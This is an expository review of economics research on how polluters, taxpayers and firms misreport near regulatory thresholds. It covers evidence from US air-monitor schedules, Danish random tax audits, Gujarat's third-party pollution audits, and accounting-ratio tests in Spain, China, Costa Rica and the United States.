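When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others. So the gap came from polluters cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to unmonitored ones, and total pollution was slightly lower as a result.

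A gap of 1.6 percent is too small to matter to most counties, but it was more than 7 percent when it was most useful, after a month in which a county's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms. If a county averages 14.9 micrograms on monitored days and pollution is 7 percent higher on other days, its true average is about 15.8, which is over the limit even though every reading is accurate.

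Local governments probably contributed to this. A single factory has little influence over a county's average and doesn't usually know last month's readings, whereas local agencies know those readings. When these agencies expect dirty air, they also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue a new warning on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't explain much of the gap. But they are among the few steps an outsider can observe directly.

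### Monitors that stop on bad days

Even an air pollution monitor that should run every day can miss the most polluted days. American states operate the monitors used to determine whether they comply with federal limits, and a monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period. The EPA leaves missing days out of its calculations. Many of the same state agencies forecast air quality, so they know in advance which days would be most useful to miss.

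In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. An air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) used 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014 to check whether this monitor often stopped when officials expected dirty air. The monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of days, but on only about 60 percent of alert days.

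With just 21 alerts, the change in the monitor's output could be due to chance. Mu and colleagues therefore assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and calculated the change around each set of dates. Only 1.4 percent of the random sets produced a change as large as the real one.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country and flagged about 159 of them, or 11.7 percent. Chance alone would flag about 5 percent, so a large minority of the flagged monitors may be false positives. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 out of 86, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. This clustering is stronger evidence than the overall count because a local agency's habits could produce it and random breakdowns wouldn't.

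EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bad episode. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the peak that the maintenance was supposed to prepare them for. They also found that monitors in counties breaking a federal limit were 64 percent more likely to be flagged than monitors in other counties of the same state, which maintenance doesn't obviously explain. Weather did not help predict when monitors would stop, so storms or heat are unlikely to be the cause. None of this proves intent at any particular site.

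The reason readings are missing hardly matters for the accuracy of the data. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing fine-particle readings from nearby monitors and from a model based partly on satellite data. At flagged monitors, very dirty days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones, while at the other monitors the two sets looked the same.

### The inspector general's report

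The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes both problems. Using pollution measurements from outside the EPA's network, it found that fine-particle pollution was about 4 percent higher when daily sites were offline and 9 percent higher when sites that run every third day were offline. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent at the every-third-day sites. The two studies used different pollution data, and their disagreement makes the size of the problem uncertain.

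The EPA Office of Inspector General also reports that 35.7 percent of the part-time sites had worse air on average when they were offline. This figure means little without a benchmark, because if any difference counts, about half of all sites should have slightly worse air on their offline days by chance. A more useful finding is that 18 percent of the sites with worse offline air would go from meeting the federal limits to breaking them if the gap were taken into account. The inspector general found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any specific site. However, E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* notes that the report mentions an unnamed Texas organisation that used state data to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

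The inspector general recommended that the EPA give the schedule only to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly compare readings from its sites with other pollution measurements. The EPA agreed to both. It had already decided not to publish the schedule for 2025, according to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026).

Keeping the schedule secret should make it harder for factories to time their emissions, but the local governments that Zou suspects will still receive it. Anyone who learns one date in a fixed six-day cycle can also work out the rest. Measuring every day would remove the unmonitored days, at about twice the cost per site according to a 1993 EPA estimate. But every monitor that Mu and colleagues flagged was already supposed to run daily. To catch those, the EPA needs to make regular comparisons with outside data and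 look closely at the days when a monitor recorded nothing.

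## Evidence from random audits and field experiments

A regulator that inspects only suspicious reports learns little about the others, a problem that random audits avoid. Suppose 70 plants report between 95 and 100 tons, and the regulator randomly audits 35 of them and finds that 15 emitted more than 100. Then roughly 30 of the 70 reports are probably false. Unlike a satellite, an auditor can also apply the same legal definition as the person who filed the report.

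### The Danish audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports a large study conducted with the Danish tax authority, SKAT. The random sample included 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 others, labelled "employees" although they included pensioners and the unemployed. SKAT audited a random half of the sample on their 2006 income and did not audit the other half, even when its computers flagged a return as suspicious. The audits covered every item on the return and took up 21 percent of SKAT's auditing resources for the year. Nobody knew in advance that an audit was coming, and SKAT didn't tell people afterwards that it was part of a study.

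Danish taxpayers receive a return that SKAT has already filled in with third-party reports, mainly from employers, banks and pension funds. They can change or add to these figures. Kleven and colleagues therefore had up to three figures for each item: the third party's, the taxpayer's and the inspector's. If an employer reports pay of 300,000 kroner, the employee changes it to 280,000, and the inspector finds 310,000, the researchers count 20,000 kroner as evasion on third-party-reported income and the other 10,000 as evasion on self-reported income.

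| Type of income | Share that third parties report | Evasion on that share | Evasion on self-reported income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income, after deductions and losses | 95 percent | 0.3 percent | 37 percent |
| All income, before deductions and losses | 92 percent | 0.2 percent | 16 percent |
| Self-employment income | 11 percent | 0.9 percent | 12 percent |

Overall, inspectors found evasion worth 1.8 percent of net income. Self-reported income made up about 5 percent of the total but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion.

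The 37 percent figure is a share of a small net amount, self-reported income minus self-reported deductions. If someone has 100,000 kroner of self-reported income and 60,000 of self-reported deductions, hiding 15,000 of the income is 15 percent of the income but 37.5 percent of the net. The figure also includes all inflated deductions, even those for which SKAT had a third-party report, because Kleven and colleagues couldn't separate these from the rest in their data. The 16 percent figure is a better guide to how much income people hid. A preliminary draft, *An Experimental Evaluation of Tax Evasion and Tax Enforcement in Denmark* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2008), put evasion on self-reported items at about 12 percent. The abstract of the published version, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), gives no percentages and describes evasion as "close to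 zero" on third-party-reported income and "substantial" on self-reported income. By any of these measures, evasion was much higher on self-reported income than on third-party-reported income.

SKAT didn't decide at random which income third parties report, so the contrast could partly reflect the kind of people who have self-reported income. The figures for self-employment income are evidence against this, because the self-employed evade very little on income that client firms report paying them, but a lot on the rest. Personal characteristics also explained little of who had a return corrected. Sex, age, marital status, church membership, home ownership, place of residence and type of employer together accounted for about 2 percent of the variation, while the presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's own warning flags, accounted for 17 percent.

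### Why low audit rates can produce honest reports

SKAT normally audits about 4 percent of returns and rarely imposes fines, so a simple calculation suggests that almost everyone should cheat. Kleven and colleagues explain why they don't with a model of a taxpayer who cares only about her expected income. Let p be the chance that SKAT detects her evasion, θ the fine as a share of the unpaid tax, and ε the percentage by which p rises when she hides 1 percent more. She hides income until

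p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1

Kleven and colleagues, like Chetty, assume that a taxpayer who hides more income is more likely to be caught. A baker who leaves out some cash sales may face a 5 percent chance of detection. If he also leaves out wages from a second job, SKAT's computers will flag the mismatch with his employer's report, and the chance jumps to nearly 100 percent. He therefore stops when the only income left to hide is income that someone else has reported. At that point the chance of detection is still low, but ε is very high because hiding more would raise that chance sharply.

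The tax rate doesn't appear in this condition because a higher rate raises the gain from hiding a krone, the back tax and the fine in the same proportion. Under other assumptions about fines and detection, a higher marginal rate can increase evasion or reduce it. So we can't tell from theory whether people who bunch at a kink are hiding income because of the higher rate.

### Bunching before and after the audits

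Kleven and colleagues used the audits to distinguish misreporting from real changes in income. In 2006, the marginal tax rate in Denmark rose from 49 to 62 percent at a taxable income of 318,700 kroner. Among the self-employed, almost five times as many people reported an income within 1,500 kroner of this threshold as in neighbouring bands of the same width. The researchers plotted the distribution of incomes as people had reported them, and again after inspectors had corrected them. In the second plot, someone who earned 340,000 kroner but reported 318,000 leaves the cluster, while someone who really earned 318,000 stays.

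They did the same for stock income, which consists of dividends and gains from selling shares. The rate on this income rose from 28 to 43 percent at 88,600 kroner for a married couple, and the band at that kink held about ten times as many people as its neighbours. They then used Saez's method to turn the bunching in each distribution into an elasticity:

| | Elasticity from reported income | Elasticity from audited income | Difference | Share that survived the audit |
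|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income of the self-employed | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 64 percent |
| Stock income of all taxpayers | 2.24 | 1.99 | 0.25 (not statistically different from zero) | 89 percent |

Evasion that inspectors found made up a little over a third of the response for the self-employed and hardly any of it for stock income. These shares are more reliable than the elasticities. Blomquist and colleagues showed that an elasticity estimated from a kink depends on an assumption about the unobserved distribution, but a wrong assumption would distort both columns in about the same way.

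Kleven and colleagues didn't run this test for wage earners. It would have shown little, because inspectors corrected so few wages that the distributions before and after correction would have been almost identical. If wage earners bunch at a kink, nearly all of them must be doing so lawfully, unless they and their employers agree on false figures. The monthly payroll records in the study by Kreiner and colleagues show one lawful method, postponing pay until January.

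Bunching that remains after an audit can still be avoidance, since an inspector has no reason to correct a lawful arrangement. SKAT's inspectors believed this explained almost all of the bunching in stock income. The owner of a small company chooses her dividend each year, so she can pay herself exactly 88,600 kroner and leave the rest of the profit in the company. Her return is accurate, and the company's profit is unchanged. For the self-employed, the remaining bunching could come from shorter hours or from invoices delayed until the new year, and we can't tell which from the audits.

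### What the inspectors could have missed

The larger problem is evasion that the inspectors didn't find. If a carpenter takes cash for a job and leaves no record, his income stays at the kink after the audit and looks lawful. The American tax authority tried to allow for this in its own random audits by multiplying the evasion that inspectors found without third-party reports by 3.28. The multiplier comes from a 1976 survey and is very imprecise, and Kleven and colleagues sensibly didn't apply it to Denmark. But multiplying the 0.05 for the self-employed by 3.28 gives 0.16, which is more than the whole response of 0.14. So undetected evasion could account for all the bunching that survived. The conclusion that most of the bunching was lawful depends on the inspectors having found most of the evasion.

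The calculation can also err in the other direction, by overstating the evasion that the kink causes. Suppose a shopkeeper hides 20,000 kroner every year, whatever the tax rate. When the higher rate comes in, she works less until her *reported* income falls to the kink at 318,700. The audit raises her income to 338,700, and the calculation counts her as someone who evaded tax because of the kink, although her only response to it was to work less. The drop in bunching therefore shows how many reports at the kink were false, but not how many people falsified them because of it.

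Some of the corrections were for honest mistakes, which inspectors often can't distinguish from fraud. But the inspectors found very little overstated income, and if most errors were honest, we would expect people to overstate their income about as often as they understate it. This is good evidence of deliberate evasion, as long as inspectors looked equally hard for both kinds of error.

### Letters that could change only the report

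In April 2008, SKAT, the Danish tax agency, sent letters to a random two-thirds of the employees in the sample. It told half of the recipients that it would audit their next return, and the other half that the chance of an audit was 50 percent. The returns covered income from 2007, which the recipients could no longer change, so any increase in reported income caused by the letters was a change in reporting only.

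Without a letter, 13.4 percent of people changed the net income on the return that SKAT had filled in for them. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra changes increased taxable income. Letters stating that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of those stating a 50 percent chance of one. The letters had a stronger effect on people SKAT hadn't audited the year before, probably because those it had audited were already more careful.

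The earlier audits also had an effect a year later, when the audited half of the sample raised their reported income by about 2,550 kroner more per person than the other half. Self-reported income accounted for 91 percent of this difference, and third-party-reported income showed no clear change. This is weaker evidence of a pure reporting effect than the letters provide, because people were audited during 2007 and could still change how much they worked that year.

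A regulator could use the same method at a threshold by sending letters to a random half of the parties after the year ends but before reports are due. If fewer recipients than non-recipients then report a figure just below the threshold, some of the non-recipients are probably misreporting. SKAT's letters weren't designed for this, and they left out the self-employed, who had the most opportunity to evade.

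### Auditors who worked for the plants

The Danish inspectors worked for the tax authority and gained nothing by finding a return correct, but auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a strong reason to report favourable results, because the factories they audited chose and paid them. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit by a private firm. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the laboratory work and visits would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

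Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
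- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the colleges'.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

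The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit and 7 percent were above it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not, which suggests that the auditors misreported. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to meet the limit, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too.

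The colleges took their readings on a different day from the auditors, but the experiment shows that this does not explain the gap between them. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters for the visit, much as some American counties seem to have had cleaner air on monitored days. Emissions also vary from day to day, which would spread out the colleges' readings. Both points apply equally to plants under the new rules, yet auditors there reported far more violations than auditors under the old ones.

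| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29 percent | 5 percent |

The last row is the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit minus the share that the colleges reported as within it. The new rules cut this gap by about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

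Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues point out that each might fail without the others. For example, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Auditors' reported pollution readings at the treated plants had been falling, but they jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the new year, so this evidence is weaker than the randomized comparison.

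### Real reductions in Gujarat

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants themselves. The experiment is unusual because it measures both misreporting, by comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges', and real changes in emissions, through this later survey.

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. One of the measures was biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with the amount of organic waste in water. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in this measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, though that estimate is imprecise. Air pollution showed no clear change.

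Over the two years, auditors reported about 0.10 standard deviations more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others, because underreporting fell by more than pollution did. A regulator who saw only the audit reports would have wrongly concluded that the new rules increased pollution.

The real reductions also occurred far from the legal limit. Nearly all the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because an honest report was much more likely to bring a severe penalty for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the electricity. Above ten times the limit,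 more than 70 percent were.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

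Around 30 percent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, under either set of rules. Some of these plants may have been among the dirtiest, and better auditors can't correct a report that a plant never files. The later survey doesn't have this gap because it also covered plants that had filed nothing.

### How far the results carry over

In Denmark, third parties such as employers and banks report 95 percent of net income, and they usually gain nothing from helping a taxpayer cheat. Kleven and colleagues note that third-party reporting can fail in small firms, where an employer and a worker can more easily agree to report a false wage. A country with many small cash businesses would have more evasion even if its people were as honest as the Danes. If the only third party is a firm that the regulated party chooses and pays, its report may be no more reliable than the old audits in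 Gujarat.

In Gujarat, the authorities had cut off electricity or water to about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the study, so truthful reports of heavy pollution had consequences. If a regulator never acts on reports, plants have no reason to pollute less when the reports become accurate. The experiment also lasted only two years. If the system had continued, the colleges might have started to take bribes and needed checking themselves.

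Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study, the pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also describes 2015 guidelines that require random assignment. A statewide system has no comparison group under the old rules, so it's much harder to tell whether auditors have remained honest.

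## Evidence from what else changes near a threshold

Denmark could afford to audit thousands of people at random, but most regulators have to work with the forms that firms and taxpayers send in. These forms usually contain several figures, and when one of them bunches near a threshold, the others can help explain why. A firm's tax return, for example, shows its purchases and wages as well as its sales. Purchases and wages should fall if the firm really produces less, but not if it only hides sales.

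### How ratios can expose hidden sales

Suppose a tax office watches firms more closely once their annual sales exceed €6 million, and a furniture maker has annual sales of €6.4 million. It spends €4.8 million a year on timber and other materials and pays €0.96 million in wages. Its owner wants to report sales of exactly €6 million.

| What the owner does | Reported sales (€ million) | Reported materials | Reported wages | Materials as a share of sales | Wages as a share of sales |
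|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything truthfully | 6.4 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 75 percent | 15 percent |
| Makes and sells less furniture | 6.0 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 75 percent | 15 percent |
| Moves some orders to a sister company | 6.0 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 75 percent | 15 percent |
| Hides some sales | 6.0 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 80 percent | 16 percent |
| Hides sales, invents some purchases and pays some wages in cash | 6.0 | 4.92 | 0.84 | 82 percent | 14 percent |
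| Hides sales and also the materials and wages behind them | 6.0 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 75 percent | 15 percent |

If the owner hides €0.4 million of sales, materials rise to 80 percent of reported sales, while a real cut in production leaves them at 75 percent. But an owner who hides both the sales and the timber and wages that went into them reports the same figures as one who cut production, as does an owner who lawfully moves orders to a sister company.

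Researchers don't know what a given firm's ratios should be, so they compare the average just below the threshold with the average just above it. Suppose 100 firms report sales slightly under €6 million. Thirty of them are hiding sales and have a materials ratio of 80 percent, while the other 70 are honest and have a ratio of 75 percent. The average below the threshold is then 76.5 percent, against 75 percent above it. The gap would be the same if only 15 firms were hiding sales and their ratio was 85 percent, so its size doesn't show how many firms are hiding sales.

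### Spanish firms below €6 million

Spain has had a threshold like this since 1995. Firms with revenue above €6 million come under the tax authority's Large Taxpayers Unit, which has more auditors per firm and more experienced auditors than the rest of the authority. Tax rates and paperwork don't change at the threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They found clear bunching just below €6 million, and estimated that the firms that bunched reported €276,000 to €520,000 less revenue than they would have without the unit.

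They then worked out how the ratios should change at the threshold under different explanations. A real cut in sales has a subtler effect here than in the furniture example, because a firm that could sell €6.4 million but holds back to €6 million is more productive than one that can only manage €6 million. It therefore needs fewer materials and workers for each euro of sales, so real cuts should make both ratios slightly lower just below the threshold than just above it.

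| Explanation for the bunching | Materials ratio on crossing the line upwards | Wage ratio on crossing the line upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firms really produce less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hide sales | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hide sales, overstate materials and understate wages | Falls | Rises |
| Spanish data | Falls from almost 80 to 78 percent | Rises from about 10 to 11 percent |

Firms had a reason to falsify both inputs. Invented purchases reduced profit tax and value-added tax. A firm that paid some wages in cash and left them out of its accounts would report more taxable profit, but it would still pay slightly less tax overall, because payroll tax was 38 percent of wages and the profit tax rate was 30 to 35 percent.

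The Spanish data fit only the explanation in which firms falsify their inputs as well as their sales. But the unit also changes how firms above the line report, which weakens the comparison. Taxable profit averaged about 5 percent of revenue below €6 million and 6 percent above it, and this gap persisted among firms too far from the line to have bunched. The closer monitoring probably makes larger firms report more honestly. That alone could lower the materials ratio and raise the wage ratio at the line, even if every firm that bunched had really cut its production.

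A rough calculation supports this. The bunching estimates imply that firms avoiding the unit made up just under a quarter of those reporting between €5.7 million and €6 million. If these firms alone had lowered the average wage ratio from 11 to 10 percent, they would have had to report wages of less than 7 percent of revenue, leaving out around 40 percent of their payroll. More likely, many firms below the line understate their wages, whether or not they bunch. So there is good evidence of false reporting below €6 million, but the ratios don't show how the bunching firms got below that line.

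Differences between sectors also make it more likely that those firms were hiding sales. Bunching was strongest in sectors that sell mostly to other businesses, such as transport and metal manufacturing, where the average response was €110,000 to €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was only €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers keep invoices, so extra auditors can catch a metalworks that leaves out a sale much more easily than a bar that does the same. A metalworks with something to hide therefore has more reason to avoid extra auditors. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an honest firm with thousands of invoices might also want to avoid a long audit.

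Spain also taxed small firms' profits at 5 percentage points below the normal rate. The revenue limit for this lower rate rose from €1.5 million in 1995 to €8 million in 2007, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at any of the limits. Firms that didn't shrink to get a tax cut are unlikely to have shrunk just to avoid more auditors, unless they were evading tax.

Some firms may have stayed below €6 million by splitting in two. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention anecdotal evidence of this from Spain and a study that found it in Japan. A firm that divides its sales and costs in the same proportion keeps the same ratios of costs to sales, so researchers would need ownership records to detect the split.

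### When firms make up their costs

A firm that wants to report less profit can understate its revenue or overstate its costs. In Costa Rica, a firm whose revenue crosses a threshold pays a higher tax rate on its whole profit. In *Corporate Taxation under Weak Enforcement*, Bachas and Soto (2021) separated the revenue response from the cost response by combining the bunching in revenue with the differences between firms on either side of a threshold. Firms facing the higher rate reduced their revenue slightly and increased their reported costs considerably. The elasticity of taxable profit was between 3 and 5, far above the income elasticities in most studies of individual taxpayers.

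An invented example shows how such a large number can arise. A firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80. Its tax rate rises from 10 to 20 percent, so the share of profit it keeps falls from 90 to 80 percent. With an elasticity of 4, its reported profit drops from 20 to about 12.5. If its revenue stays the same, its reported costs have to rise from 80 to 87.5, an increase of only about 9 percent. Profit here is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either has a big effect on it.

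Bachas and Soto's *Online Appendix* contains a model of this choice. When all costs are deductible, the firm maximises

(1 − t) × revenue − true costs + t × reported costs − cost of misreporting

where t is the tax rate. As in Chetty's model of hidden income, the firm cheats until the last false euro costs as much as the tax it saves. The rate doesn't affect how much the firm produces, because the tax takes away a share of each extra euro of revenue and gives back the same share of each extra euro of cost. In this model, a higher rate leads to more false costs and no less production. The threshold itself still gives firms just above it a reason to reduce revenue.

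The model assumes that changes in revenue are real and that the extra costs are false, but tax returns can't confirm either assumption. A shop can lower its reported revenue by leaving out cash sales, and its owner can lawfully raise its costs, for example by paying herself a higher salary. The study's split between revenue and costs is therefore more convincing than its split between real changes and misreporting.

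Better checks on one figure can also lead firms to falsify another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite a study of Ecuador by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, in which firms reported higher costs in response to better outside information about their revenue. Similarly, when the American tax authority began to receive reports of small businesses' card sales, those businesses declared more expenses, and their taxable income hardly changed.

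The most useful companion figure is therefore one that the firm has little reason or opportunity to falsify, such as one from the French payroll records. For the furniture maker, the power company's record of electricity use would be better evidence than the firm's own figure for timber.

### Relabelled research in China

Sometimes firms want to be above a threshold. China's InnoCom programme taxes the profits of certified high-tech firms at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Since 2008 the minimum has been 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms.

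Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms in each size group bunched only at their own group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, began to bunch only when they lost those rates, so the tax cut clearly caused the bunching. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2011 the tax cut raised reported research spending by 25 percent among large firms in the affected range, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones.

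Chinese accounting rules make it possible to check part of this increase, because they treat research as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and similar costs. For example, a firm with sales of 300 million yuan has to spend 9 million on research but might spend only 8 million. Its other administrative costs would stay the same if it spent another million on hiring researchers, but would fall by a million if it counted a million yuan of office salaries as research.

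Chen and colleagues found that these other costs dropped sharply at each group's threshold, by 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, 1.3 percent for medium firms and 1.4 percent for small ones. For a large firm, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending it needs to qualify. Each group's costs showed no such drop at the other groups' thresholds, and costs outside the administrative category didn't change.

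A firm could also reach the required share by understating its sales, but average sales showed no break at the thresholds. Firms also did not overstate their sales to get into a larger size group with a lower requirement. Business partners' invoices make sales hard to falsify, and managers may not want to understate them because sales affect how their own performance is judged.

Chen and colleagues built a model to estimate, from the drop in other administrative costs, what share of reported research spending was relabelled. Each firm in the model chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms resembled the real large firms in their research spending, their productivity and the drop in their other administrative costs. In this model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of the research that participating firms report, and the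 rest is real. The relabelled share ranges from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth.

Most of the real research would have happened without the programme, so these shares make the response look more genuine than it was. In the model, the median increase in real research is 16.4 percent. A firm that reports 100 yuan of research, of which 76 are real, would therefore have spent about 65 without the tax cut. Its reported research rose by 35 yuan, of which 11 were new research and 24 were relabelled spending. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that around two-thirds of the increase in reported research was relabelling.

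The drop in other costs may have an innocent explanation too. Before a tax cut depended on it, a firm may not have bothered to separate its engineers' salaries from general overheads. If it then starts separating them, the new research figure is accurate and the old one was too low. Firms may also really have moved money from administration to research. Chen and colleagues recalculated their results assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and most of their estimates barely changed. But a quarter is arbitrary, and we can't tell from the tax returns whether the true share is larger.

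The size of the reward also affects the mix of real and false responses. In a simulation with a 6 percent threshold for large firms, Chen and colleagues lowered the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent. The simulated firms did more real research, but the relabelled share of their reported research also rose by almost 10 percentage points.

### Firms that were different to begin with

A ratio can jump at a threshold even if no firm near it misreports or changes how it works. Wholesalers spend most of their revenue on goods and need few staff, while hotels spend much more on wages. If wholesalers find it easier than hotels to turn down an order and stay below the threshold, more of the firms just below it will be wholesalers, and that group will have a high materials ratio and a low wage ratio, as in Spain.

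Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez considered a version of this problem. Firms with many employees might bunch less because any employee could report the fraud, so the firms left above the threshold would be more labour-intensive. Across 16 sectors, they found no significant relationship between the typical number of employees and the amount of bunching. This is a weak check, because a firm with many employees doesn't necessarily spend a large share of its revenue on wages, and firms also differ within sectors. They also found that wholesalers bunched more than hotels and restaurants, which is some reason for concern. But they found similar jumps in reported profit and value added within each of five broad sectors, which is more reassuring because the mix of industries matters less there.

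In China, firms that joined the programme were about 13.5 percent more productive than firms in the affected range that didn't. Well-run firms may have lower overheads, which could explain some of the drop in administrative costs. But firms further above the thresholds, which could also get the tax cut, did not have unusually low administrative costs. Chen and colleagues used a separate method designed to deal with this kind of selection, and still found that the programme reduced the other administrative costs firms reported.

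### Wages and self-employment income in the United States

Differences between groups also complicate the best-known American example, the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid parents. In 2010, a parent of two received 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum of $5,036 at about $12,600 of earnings. As earnings rose further, the credit stayed level at first and then fell.

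This gives some people a reason to report *more* than they earned. A self-employed cleaner with two children who earned $9,000 would get a credit of $3,600. If she reported $12,600, she would get about $1,400 more, less some extra self-employment tax.

In the 2010 version of his study, Saez found clear bunching around the point where the credit reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain this. The self-employed can misstate their income more easily because no employer reports it.

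Self-employed people can also choose their hours more easily than most employees. A cleaner might really take on just enough jobs to earn $12,600. *EITC and the Self-employed* (2014) tested this explanation by comparing estimates from two data sets in which people had different incentives to misreport their income. It concluded that most of the bunching came from false reports, and that the credit's real effect on work was similar for employees and the self-employed. If flexible hours were the cause, the self-employed should have shown a larger real effect.

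Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, cite their own analysis of tax audits, which also attributes most of the sharp bunching to false reports. They used the bunching to find out where people understood the credit. In Chicago in 2008, 6.5 percent of people who claimed the credit were self-employed and reported earnings exactly at the point that gave the largest refund. In Rapid City, South Dakota, the figure was 0.6 percent.

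Most of this difference seems to come from what people know about the credit. People who moved to an area with more bunching began to report incomes that earned them larger credits. Those who moved to an area with less bunching kept getting large credits, which suggests they had learned how the credit worked and remembered it. Local differences in tax honesty explained little of the variation.

Chetty and colleagues then looked at wages in the same neighbourhoods. Wages didn't bunch anywhere, but there was other evidence that employees responded to the credit. The researchers followed parents before and after the birth of a first child, which makes a family eligible for the full credit. Before the birth, wages followed similar paths in areas with a lot of self-employed bunching and areas with little. Afterwards, wages in the areas with more bunching moved closer to the range that gives the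 largest credit. The birth of a third child, which didn't increase the credit in those years, had no such effect.

These changes in earnings raised the total credit families received by about 5 percent. The changes are probably real, since few people misstate their wages. Employees can seldom control exactly how much they earn, so their response is too spread out to show up as bunching. A search only for a spike at the threshold would have found mostly false reports and missed most of the real response.

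### Danish owners who moved income between years

People who land exactly on a threshold may have done so lawfully. Danish business owners can leave some profit in the business and pay themselves later, and the University of Copenhagen's *Daniel le Maire og Bertel Schjerning får optaget artikel* (2013) explains that this lets them legally place their taxable income right at a kink.

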